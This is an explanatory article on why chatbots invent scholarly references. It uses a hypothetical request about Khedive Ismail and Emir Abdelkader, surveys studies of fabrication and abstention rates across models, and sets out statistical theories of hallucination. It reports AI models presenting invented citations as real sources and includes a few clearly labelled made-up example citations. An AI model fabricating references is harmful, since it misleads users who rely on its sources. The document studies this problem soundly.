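# Why chatbots invent references instead of saying they have no source

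## What a fabricated reference is, and an example from nineteenth-century history

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce one when asked for a source. It tends to look right because it has an author, a title, a publisher and a year. Someone who types "Give me a scholarly source on Khedive Ismail's relationship with Emir Abdelkader" may get such a reference when the right answer is that the chatbot has no source. Researchers treat this as a kind of hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact.

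The request is hypothetical and does not record any chatbot's actual answer. It makes a good example because both men are famous but their dealings with each other are obscure.

### Ismail and Abdelkader

Ismail Pasha ruled Egypt from January 1863 to 1879 as viceroy for the Ottoman sultan, who later let him use the grander title of khedive. Abdelkader (about 1808 to 1883) was an Algerian religious scholar who led the resistance to the French conquest until he surrendered in 1847. France had promised him exile in the East but held him prisoner until 1852. He settled in Damascus in 1855 and became a celebrity in Europe in 1860, when he and his followers sheltered thousands of Christians from a massacre there.

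The Suez Canal is the main connection between the two men. Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat who promoted it, had visited Abdelkader, then a captive, in 1848 and went to Damascus in 1861 to ask for his help. The closest thing to a study of what followed is Kilali's (2020) article *Interroger le rôle d'Abd el-Kader dans le percement de l'isthme de Suez*, published in a French doctoral-school journal. According to Kilali, the emir argued for the canal among Arab religious authorities, recruited labourers from the Hejaz and Yemen, and stayed at the works three times.

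His known journeys through Egypt fall early in Ismail's reign. He left Damascus for Mecca in January 1863, the month Ismail came to power, and spent a few weeks in Cairo on the way. He came back through Alexandria in June 1864. Accounts differ on who gave him land in Egypt. In one version, the viceroy gave him a large estate, and he was arranging the papers for it in Alexandria that summer. In Kilali's version, Lesseps offered him the land, at Bir Abou Bellah in the isthmus, with the canal company's consent. Administrators in Paris then feared he would use his position to return to politics, so Lesseps asked him to drop his plans to expand the estate, and he did.

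The canal opened in November 1869 with several days of festivities. Van Dijk names Ismail as the host and describes the French imperial yacht leading a procession of ships down the canal on 17 November. Abdelkader was there. Kilali quotes the historian Thérèse Charles-Vallin, who places him among the guests of honour, aboard the French frigate *Forbin*. She quotes a company administrator who was struck by the sight of him in a white burnous, with the grand cross of the Legion of Honour as his only ornament. The account by the Fondation Napoléon, a French historical foundation, lists the empress, the emperor of Austria and various princes and ambassadors, but not Abdelkader. This omission is weak evidence that he was absent, since Egypt Today's *Learn about guests of Egypt at opening of Suez Canal* (2022) puts the number of guests at six thousand.

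His presence is weak evidence of a friendship with Ismail, though. According to *Voyage des souverains*, an illustrated account of the inauguration, Ismail travelled to Europe that summer to invite the sovereigns himself. But Kilali writes that Lesseps invited Abdelkader.

Kilali does discuss the relationship itself, saying that Abdelkader's popularity in Egypt made the viceroy jealous and that Ismail received him with icy correctness in 1869. Kilali attributes the account of the icy reception to Colonel Charles Henry Churchill, the emir's English biographer, but Churchill's *Life of Abdel Kader* came out in 1867, two years before the reception. The page numbers in the footnote, 27 and 28, belong to a French translation that appeared in Algiers in 1991. They are so low that the words probably come from an introduction added to that edition. The claim about jealousy appears to rest on the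 same pages. Ismail may well have disliked the emir, but a careful historian would want to know who first reported it.

Little has been written even about Abdelkader's part in the canal, a broader subject than the relationship. Kilali complains of this gap, and the footnotes support the complaint, since the biographies that mention the episode give it between two and four pages each. An Arabic article by Yamani (يماني, 2022), *Aspects of the humanity of prince 'Abd el-Kader through the Suez canal project*, covers similar ground. According to its abstract, which names Lesseps but not Ismail, most studies concentrate on the emir's earlier career in Algeria.

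Seven web searches for this example, in English, French and Arabic, found no work devoted to the two men's relationship. A dedicated study may still exist, because seven searches is a modest effort, web searches miss many theses, undigitised journals and archival papers, and the emir's name has several common spellings (Abdelkader, Abd el-Kader, Abd al-Qadir, Abdel Kader). The searches do suggest that such a study is hard to find, so a person or a chatbot that cannot name one is not at fault.

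### How the answer can go wrong

Only some faulty answers to the request cite a work that does not exist. The faulty citations below are all made up for illustration.

The clearest kind of fabricated reference cites a wholly invented work, such as "A. N. Other, *The Khedive and the Emir: Ismail Pasha, Abd al-Qadir and the Politics of Exile*, 1994". A chatbot would replace the placeholder name with a believable one and would probably add a university press. It might also attach an invented title to a real author, as in "C. H. Churchill, *Abdel Kader at the Court of Cairo*, London, 1868". This kind of fabrication is harder to catch because a quick search confirms that Churchill existed and wrote about Abdelkader.

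Some references name real works but get details wrong. The second volume of Douin's *Histoire du règne du Khédive Ismail* (1934) covers the years 1867 to 1873 and was printed in Rome. If a chatbot gave the place as Paris and the year as 1943, a reader could still find the book by its author and title. Such errors do not show that a chatbot invented anything, because human records contain them too. Yamani's article is real, but e-Marefa lists it as pages 1 to 11 of its issue, while the Algerian journal platform lists it as pages 731 to 750. Kilali's use of Churchill for an event of 1869 is a similar human error.

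A chatbot can also cite a real work, with every detail correct, that does not cover the topic. One such work is Kilali's (2025) article *A Critical Look at the Relationship between Emir Abd al-Qadir and King Louis Philippe*, whose title sounds very close to the request. But Louis-Philippe died in 1850, thirteen years before Ismail came to power. If a chatbot cited the article as a source on Ismail, a reader would find it in a catalogue and would have to open it, or think about the dates, to see the problem.

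Here, "fabricated reference" means only a reference to a work that does not exist. A search in a good catalogue catches most of these, but someone has to read a real source to find out that it is irrelevant.

### A good answer

A chatbot with no search tool could reasonably write something like this:

> I don't know of a scholarly book or article devoted to Khedive Ismail's relationship with Emir Abdelkader, though there may be one. The two men were connected mainly through the Suez Canal. Abdelkader supported Ferdinand de Lesseps's project, passed through Egypt in 1863 and 1864, and attended the opening in November 1869, which Ismail hosted. I have seen claims that Ismail resented the emir's popularity, but I can't tell you where they come from, so I would check them before using them. I would start with Ahmed Bouyerdene's biography *Abd el-Kader: l'harmonie des contraires* (2008) and Douin's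 *Histoire du règne du Khédive Ismail*. Lesseps's memoirs, *Souvenirs de quarante ans* (1887), discuss Abdelkader, and the archives of the Suez Canal Company may hold letters. I can't promise that any of these covers Ismail and the emir together in much detail. It may help to search for "Abd el-Kader" and "Abd al-Qadir" as well.

The first paragraph is an abstention, an answer that declines to give the fact or source in question. The chatbot declines only to name a dedicated study, and it still gives the history and suggests some places to look. It also doesn't say that no study exists, which is another claim it could not back up.

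Every work in the answer is real, and a reader can check that quickly. The Online Books Page, a catalogue of freely readable books, links to page images of Lesseps's memoirs. A better-informed answer could add Kilali's 2020 article, or Abd al-Rahman al-Rafi'i's history of Ismail's era, which the Institut du monde arabe (2024) includes in its teaching file on the canal. The answer is already good without them, but it would not be if the chatbot put in a title that merely sounded right.

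### How a chatbot writes, and why references are a hard case

A language model produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, which engineers call tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model takes the request and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is therefore a product:

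P(answer | request) = P(x₁ | request) × P(x₂ | request, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The model doesn't look up books at any step of this procedure unless the developer has connected it to a search tool.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the request about Ismail, it might go on with three more requests from an imaginary exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on worked examples of good answers, on human or automated judgements of which answer is better, and by reinforcement learning,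 in which an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A chatbot's tendency to fabricate or abstain could come from either stage, and much of the disagreement over causes is about how much each stage contributes.

Calibration is the match between the probability a model assigns to its answers being correct and how often they are correct. If a model assigns each of 100 references a 70 percent chance of being correct, it is well calibrated at that level if about 70 check out, and overconfident if only 40 do. Good calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication. A model could accurately assign a title a 5 percent chance of being real and still print it, because its training has made writing a title more probable than saying it has no source.

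References are easy for such a system to imitate because its training text contains a vast number of them, and nearly all follow the same few patterns. Suppose the chatbot has begun its answer with "A useful study is". A surname is now a likely continuation, probably one that fits the field. Next comes a title, likely to contain both men's names and perhaps a colon, then a publisher, for which a university press is a safe guess, and then a year in the past few decades. Each choice is sensible given the ones before it, but none depends on the book being real. Once the surname is on the page, the rest of a reference is likely to follow. The chatbot can still back out in the next sentence, but few documents in its training text do that.

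A model that has learned the general story of the canal's opening can describe it correctly in many ways, but a given book has only one correct author and title. Suppose, for illustration, that a reference has five parts and that a model gets each part right six times in ten for some half-learned work. If the parts were independent, the whole reference would be right with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, roughly one time in thirteen. In reality, the parts are linked. Bibliographies repeat the author, title and date of Churchill's *Life* as a unit, and a model that has learned the unit gets everything right at once. A model has much less to learn from when few people cite a work, a problem that has its own statistical theory.

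Scholarly writing also gives a model few examples of writers saying they have no source. Authors who know of no source on a point usually leave the point out or make it without a footnote, and a bibliography doesn't list the books its compiler looked for and couldn't find.

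## How often models fabricate and how often they decline

Language models rarely decline when someone asks them for a reference. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues classified 24,518 responses to such requests. In 55.4 percent of the responses, the model named a work that doesn't appear to exist, and in 1.7 percent it declined.

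The averages combine models with very different rates. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated in 98.4 percent of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, fabricated in 10.2 percent and declined in 52.1 percent.

### The test of 26 models

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, in ten fields from cardiology to public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then asked each model for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and identifier (a PubMed number or DOI). The models came from eight developers, and the oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023. None had web search, so the test measured what a model can produce from its training alone.

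A program looked up every title in four indexes of scholarly work, and the researchers checked the possible matches by hand. They called a response verifiable if the title belonged to a real paper and an identifier led to that paper, which happened 30.9 percent of the time. In another 12.0 percent of responses, the title was real but the identifier was missing or wrong. They counted a response as fabricated if no index had the title. This would include any real paper that wasn't indexed, though that should be rare in biomedicine.

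Of the 69 passages, 50 had been published with a fabricated reference and 19 with a real one. Topaz and colleagues included the 50 to see whether the same text would elicit a fabrication again. Those passages have no true missing reference, so a model can answer well only by naming some other real paper or by declining. Models may also do unusually badly on them, since a model probably invented the original references. The published figures combine the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much the 50 raise the overall fabrication rate.

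When the models fabricated, they generally invented new titles rather than repeating the old fabrications. On a scale from 0 to 1, their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the invented titles that had been in the same places.

The scoring counted any real paper as verifiable, whether or not it supported the passage, so the share of useful answers is probably below 30.9 percent. Only 14.9 percent of all responses had every field right. Among the verifiable references, the journal was correct 97.1 percent of the time and the year 95.8 percent, but the list of authors only 51.7 percent. When the list was wrong, the model usually had the first author right and made up the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about equally often, but Sonnet got the authors right in 28.7 percent of those cases and Opus in 78.7 percent.

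Larger models did better. When a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of references that could be verified rose from 0.9 percent at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 12.9 percent at 235 billion. Newer models also did better on the whole, but progress was uneven. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fabricated in 61.2 percent of responses and GPT-4o, from May 2024, in 35.9 percent. GPT-5.2, released nineteen months after GPT-4o, was no better at 36.4 percent, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, fabricated in only 14.5 percent. Some of the improvement may come from later training data rather than better models.

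### Which responses to count

The figures for the five models with the lowest fabrication rates show why the choice of denominator matters. The last column is calculated from the published figures, and the others are percentages of all responses.

| Model | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined | Fabricated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 21.3 |
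| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 18.2 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 38.4 |

A response that declines can't contain a fabricated reference. A model can therefore lower its fabrication rate by declining at random, without becoming any more accurate when it does answer. Leaving out the declined responses corrects for this:

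fabricated share of answers = fabricated share of all responses ÷ (1 − share declined)

This gives 0.102 ÷ 0.479, or 21.3 percent, for Claude Opus 4.8, which drops from first place to fourth, behind Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from fifth to ninth.

Dividing the number of invented references by all responses is the right way to estimate how many a hundred requests will return. Dividing by only the answers given is right for estimating how likely a reference the model has already supplied is to be invented. Neither rate measures how many real references a model withholds by declining, and that number can be large. Per hundred requests, Opus 4.8 gave about 8 fewer fabricated references than Opus 4.6, but also about 43 fewer verifiable ones.

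Opus 4.8's remaining answers were slightly less reliable than those of Opus 4.6, though one would expect them to be more reliable if it had declined mainly where it would otherwise have fabricated. Perhaps it declined with little regard to whether it could cite a suitable real paper. Or perhaps it could cite fewer real papers to begin with, and declining removed many of its worst answers. The test can't separate these explanations, because nobody made Opus 4.8 answer the requests it had declined. It also had only 382 responses, the fewest of any model, so small differences between it and the others mean little.

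Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 account for roughly 346 of the 409 declined responses, so the average of 1.7 percent doesn't represent a typical model. The other 24 models declined about 63 times in some 23,000 responses, or less than 0.3 percent. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 both come from Anthropic, but so does Opus 4.6, which came out three months before Opus 4.8 and almost never declined. The tendency to decline can evidently differ greatly between models from the same developer.

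Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in only 13.0 percent of responses, even though it declined in just 2.6 percent. Its fabrication rate was low mostly because it could name real papers. An explanation of fabrication has to account for two ways a model can reach a low rate, by naming real papers more often or by declining more often when it can't.

### Lists of papers in four fields

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, for lists of papers rather than a single missing reference. The requests covered about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. A program checked the audit's 69,557 citations against three indexes. The share it classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

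The instructions left the models little room to abstain, because they required at least eight citations but allowed only papers the models were confident exist. A model that was confident of only five could not meet both requirements. The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many citations as most of the others and had the lowest error rates. Naser suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confidence is high. If so, the choice of denominator is again a problem, in a different form, because a model can lower its error rate by citing fewer papers.

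The rate varied by field, from 26.6 percent for artificial intelligence to 39.4 for biomedicine, 41.8 for climate and environment, and 50.1 for structural engineering. Naser points out that researchers in artificial intelligence put most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so less of their work appears on the web. The order fits the idea that models fabricate more when they have less training data on a subject, but four fields are too few to establish it.

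These rates probably far overstate how often models invent works. Naser's program scored each citation from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real publication and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the citations that failed, 58.3 percent scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another language model search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 were real. Counting all citations in that band as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7 to 17.4 percent and narrows the range across models to 9.3 to 23.8 percent. Another 31 percent of the failures looked like garbled versions of real titles, and a reader could probably trace some of them to an actual paper. Only about one failure in ten bore little or no resemblance to anything in the indexes.

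Naser also compares two ways of wording the request. The fabrication rate was 74.1 percent for requests for recent papers and 55.0 percent for requests for "seminal" ones. Both rates are above the overall 41.7 percent, so these requests can't have produced all the citations in the total. The most likely explanation is that the total includes another condition, in which the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. Those picks would mostly be real and would lower the average. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't break the total down this way. All ten models did worse on recent papers, so the direction of the difference may well hold even if its size is uncertain.

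The most informative result about the causes of fabrication is that citations a model repeated were more likely to be real. Naser sent each request three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real publication 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those it gave in two or three runs. Similarly, titles that only one model gave matched 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for titles that three or more models gave.

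Fabricated references tend to vary each time, which fits a model that builds each one afresh from likely tokens. If they were mostly false facts the model had memorised, they should recur. The low similarity between new and old fabrications in the biomedical test also supports this explanation. Naser's figures may overstate how much more likely repeated citations are to be real, because they may include papers picked from a supplied list. Any such papers were real from the start and very likely to recur.

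He also ran a control in which he asked the models to explain the same topics and, according to the paper's appendix, told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation that his program could detect, and he concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But the result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show how often they would cite, or fabricate, if the prompt didn't mention references.

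Five models appear in both tests, and one of them ranks very differently in the two. The table gives the percentage counted as fabricated or hallucinated in each test.

| Model | One missing reference, biomedicine | List of papers, four fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 45.3 |

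Haiku 4.5 is the best of the five models at supplying a missing reference and the worst at compiling a list, while the other four keep nearly the same order. The requirement to list at least eight papers may have hurt Haiku 4.5, which otherwise declines fairly often. That can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5 still leads the biomedical test when only its answers are counted, and it is still last in Naser's audit under the more generous matching rule. Fabrication rates depend on both the model and the task, so figures from different tests can't be combined into one ranking.

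### Obscure subjects

An obscure subject, such as Ismail's dealings with Abdelkader, may be harder for a model than a famous one. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this within one discipline in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 references. Two were on major depression, which has an enormous literature, two on binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one, and two on body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance), which has the smallest.

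They checked the references more thoroughly than a program can. When a search for the title and authors failed, they looked for the article in the cited journal volume. They counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an actual work, even if some details were wrong.

GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references on depression (6 percent), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28 percent) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29 percent). The rate was much lower for depression but nearly the same for the other two disorders, so the result doesn't show fabrication rising steadily as the literature shrinks.

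For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered treatment delivered online or by app. If obscurity drives fabrication, the specialised reviews should have a higher share of fabricated references. This was true for binge eating disorder, where 11 of 24 references were fabricated in the specialised review and 6 of 36 in the overview. The opposite was true for body dysmorphic disorder, with 4 of 17 fabricated in the specialised review and 10 of 31 in the overview. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, and another run might have produced different rates. The study's significance tests also treat the 176 references as independent observations, even though all the references in a review came from the same run, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.

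In total, 99 of the 176 references (56 percent) were fabricated or wrong in some detail, so the abstract's "nearly two-thirds" overstates the problem. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who only tested whether the link worked would have missed those 21 fabrications.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and similar conditions, also found that fabrication varied by topic. It presents this pattern as a hypothesis for others to test, because one specialist chose the topics and did not sort them by how much research each had. These results and the differences between Naser's four fields make it likely that obscurity raises the rate of fabrication, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how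 much.

### History and the humanities

A short search found no test that asked models for sources on narrow historical questions, though one may well exist. The closest is in the preprint *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025). In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten relevant academic references in each of five disciplines, including art history. The share of wrong or fabricated references was lowest in art history, at 26.3 percent, and highest in mechanical engineering, at 52.5 percent.

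The type of publication explains much of this difference, so it doesn't show that chatbots know the humanities better. In the humanities they mostly offered books, and only 12.9 percent of the books were wrong or fabricated, compared with 78 percent of the journal articles. A student who asks for ten references in art history can get a good answer made up entirely of standard works. Four of the eight chatbots named Gombrich's *The Story of Art*. There is no such standard work for a question about Ismail and Abdelkader.

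In the preprint, Microsoft's Copilot also fabricated all 50 of its references, while DeepSeek and Grok fabricated none. Copilot clearly reused a pattern when it credited M. L. Green and T. J. Brown with a 2013 article in volume 27, issue 4, pages 201 to 215, in all five disciplines, changing only the title and the journal. For art history, the article was about French genre painting, and for engineering, it was about mechanical design.

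Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared references in the humanities and the natural sciences in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*. In the summer of 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write introductions to papers and found that 36 of 47 references in the humanities existed, compared with 40 of 55 in the natural sciences. The difference could easily be due to chance. Their humanities topics came from philosophy and psychology, and they deliberately excluded highly specialised subjects.

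A proper test on obscure history would be hard to score. The indexes that researchers use for biomedicine probably miss many older French books and Arabic journals, so a program that relied on them might count real works as fabricated. Someone would have to check library catalogues by hand, in several languages.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers have also looked for fabricated references in public papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Typing errors and unusual sources have always made some references impossible to match, so they used the rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 percent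 of references in PubMed Central and 0.39 percent on arXiv, which mainly carries physics, mathematics and computer science. It was highest on SSRN, a social science server, at 1.91 percent. They estimate the excess for 2025 at about 147,000 references across the four collections.

These percentages are far below the rates in the tests, but the two don't conflict. An audit of published papers divides by all references, including those that people found for themselves, and it sees only the fabrications that authors failed to remove. Roughly:

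fabricated share in print ≈ share of references that came from a model × the model's fabrication rate × share of fabrications that authors missed

Suppose 2 percent of references came from a model that fabricates 30 percent of the time, and authors missed half of the fabrications. Fabricated references would then make up 0.3 percent of those in print. The share would be the same if 10 percent of references came from a model that fabricates 3 percent of the time and authors caught none of the fabrications. Auditors can't distinguish these cases, and they usually can't find out which model an author used or whether the model had web search.

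Topaz and colleagues make much the same point about their own audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, which supplied the 50 fabricated references for their later test. The audit flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery, but could not show which models had produced them or how often. This kind of audit also cannot count abstentions, because a chatbot that declines gives the author nothing to cite.

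## The view that rare facts are too thinly learned to recall

On 9 May 2025, researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek's R1 gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave one about playing games, from MIT in 2007. The correct title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, and Kalai finished the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

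The test comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint with Kalai as lead author. All three answers are fabricated references that attach an invented title to a real author. One question can't measure how often this happens, but it is a fair example of what the preprint tries to explain. Its statistical argument is that a model trained to imitate text will make up facts it had too little chance to learn, even if every statement in the text is true. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

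### Generating answers and judging them

The argument starts with the task of judging whether a finished answer is valid, which seems easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. They prove that any language model can also be used for this task, and that a model that does it badly must also write badly. This is useful because statisticians have studied the errors made in this kind of task, called classification, for decades.

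Suppose that every plausible text is either valid or an error, with "I don't know" counting as valid. A test for the judge draws half its items from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from the errors. The judge looks up the probability that the model would write each item. It accepts the item if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The result is:

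err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for Is-It-Valid).
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors.
- δ (delta) is a calibration term. Take all the texts that the judge accepts. The model gives this group some total probability, and the group makes up some share of the training text. δ is the difference between the two.

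The proof deals separately with errors that the judge accepts and valid texts that it rejects. Each error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. But the judge accepts an error only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the same error adds more than twice as much to err.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30 percent of the training text, which adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. The model must give all the texts the judge rejects, valid or not, a total probability within δ of 30 percent. Only a small part of this, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid texts, because there are |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. So err is again at least twice the judge's mistakes, minus |V|/|E| and δ, and adding the two cases gives the bound.

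A birthday the model has never seen is a simple example. Leaving abstention aside, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

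Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The bound is informative only when δ is small, and there is good reason to expect this after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the accepted texts too little or too much probability in total, scaling all of their probabilities slightly up or down would reduce the penalty. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. Calibration here means that the model writes certain texts about as often as they occur in the training data, which is different from its confidence matching its accuracy.

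The proof does not require the model to write one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and they attribute the errors to training the model to match the distribution of text.

### Facts that appear only once

Using the bound requires a rough idea of how often the judge is wrong. The judge does well on spelling because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so its accuracy on them depends on how many the model never saw. Nobody can count those directly, but an old method can estimate their number.

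The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a botanist has recorded 1,000 plants in a notebook, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next plant has a 20 percent chance of belonging to a new species. This is because a plant picked at random from the notebook has a 20 percent chance of being one of those 200, whose species don't appear among the other 999 plants. The next plant in the field should have about the same chance of being new.

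Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to facts in training data. Their version had no questions and no abstentions, and the 2025 preprint added both. It assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that the training text either gives that answer or abstains. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99 percent:

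err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each consisting of a question and a response, sr is the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by N, and ln is the natural logarithm. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, so min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. δ is the calibration term again, with the threshold now at 1/min|E_c|. The *Nature* version keeps all these constants.

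Take 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong answers per question and perfect calibration. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so the model makes errors on at least 18 percent of questions. With much less data, the third term becomes too large for the bound to be of any use:

| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
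|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The preprint also proves a limit in the other direction. Some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 100 million examples, this comes to 20.1 percent. So in this idealised setting, the best error rate that a calibrated model can reach is very close to the singleton rate.

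A model could memorise a fact that appears only once in its training data, so the errors don't have to fall on these singletons. The unavoidable errors are on questions whose answers never appear in the data, and the singletons only help to estimate how common those questions are.

The bound is also an average over all questions, weighted by how often each comes up. A model with a 20 percent error rate might get every capital city right and nearly every minor official's birthday wrong. We therefore can't work out from the bound how likely a model is to fail on a single question, such as the one about Ismail and Abdelkader.

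### Whether references are like birthdays

A model easily learns patterns such as the format of a reference and the typical wording of a title. But no rule connects a subject to the surname of the person who happened to write about it. We would expect a model that has learned the patterns, but not who wrote about what, to produce false references that look right.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example that fits this description. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model offered an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Two of the surnames in its author list appear on a real marketing paper, the title of another real paper begins with "RFM and CLV", and the journal is real.

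Kalai and Vempala, who proved the singleton bound, don't think it explains invented references. They argue that authors and publishers want attention for their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references should then be singletons, apart from very recent ones, so it isn't statistically necessary for a model to invent references. The *Nature* version of the later paper makes the same argument.

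Both papers suggest that the model itself is at fault. A neural network has limited capacity and must store a great deal besides titles, so it can fail to retain a reference that appeared several times. A plain database of titles, built from the same training text, would be more reliable. The preprint illustrates this kind of model failure with letter counting. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's R1, which spells words out before answering, reliably counts one. The word was in V3's prompt, but V3 processes text in tokens, which are a poor basis for counting letters.

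The argument about publicity is convincing for a recent article by an author with a web page, but weaker for the older books and Arabic articles that a question about Ismail calls for, some of which may hardly appear online. The definition of a singleton also depends on questions rather than works. Several texts in a model's training data could mention Kilali's article on Abdelkader and the canal without connecting it to Ismail, whose name isn't in the title. The link between a work and its subject isn't always arbitrary, though, since a model that remembers a title can often infer what the work is about. None of these papers measures the singleton rate of references in a real training corpus, so it remains unclear how similar references are to birthdays.

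### Recall and the number of citations

If references are hard to retain, a model should do better with those it has seen more often. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. He checked the 100 references by hand, using Google Scholar. He used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its reference appears in the training data. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 were invented.

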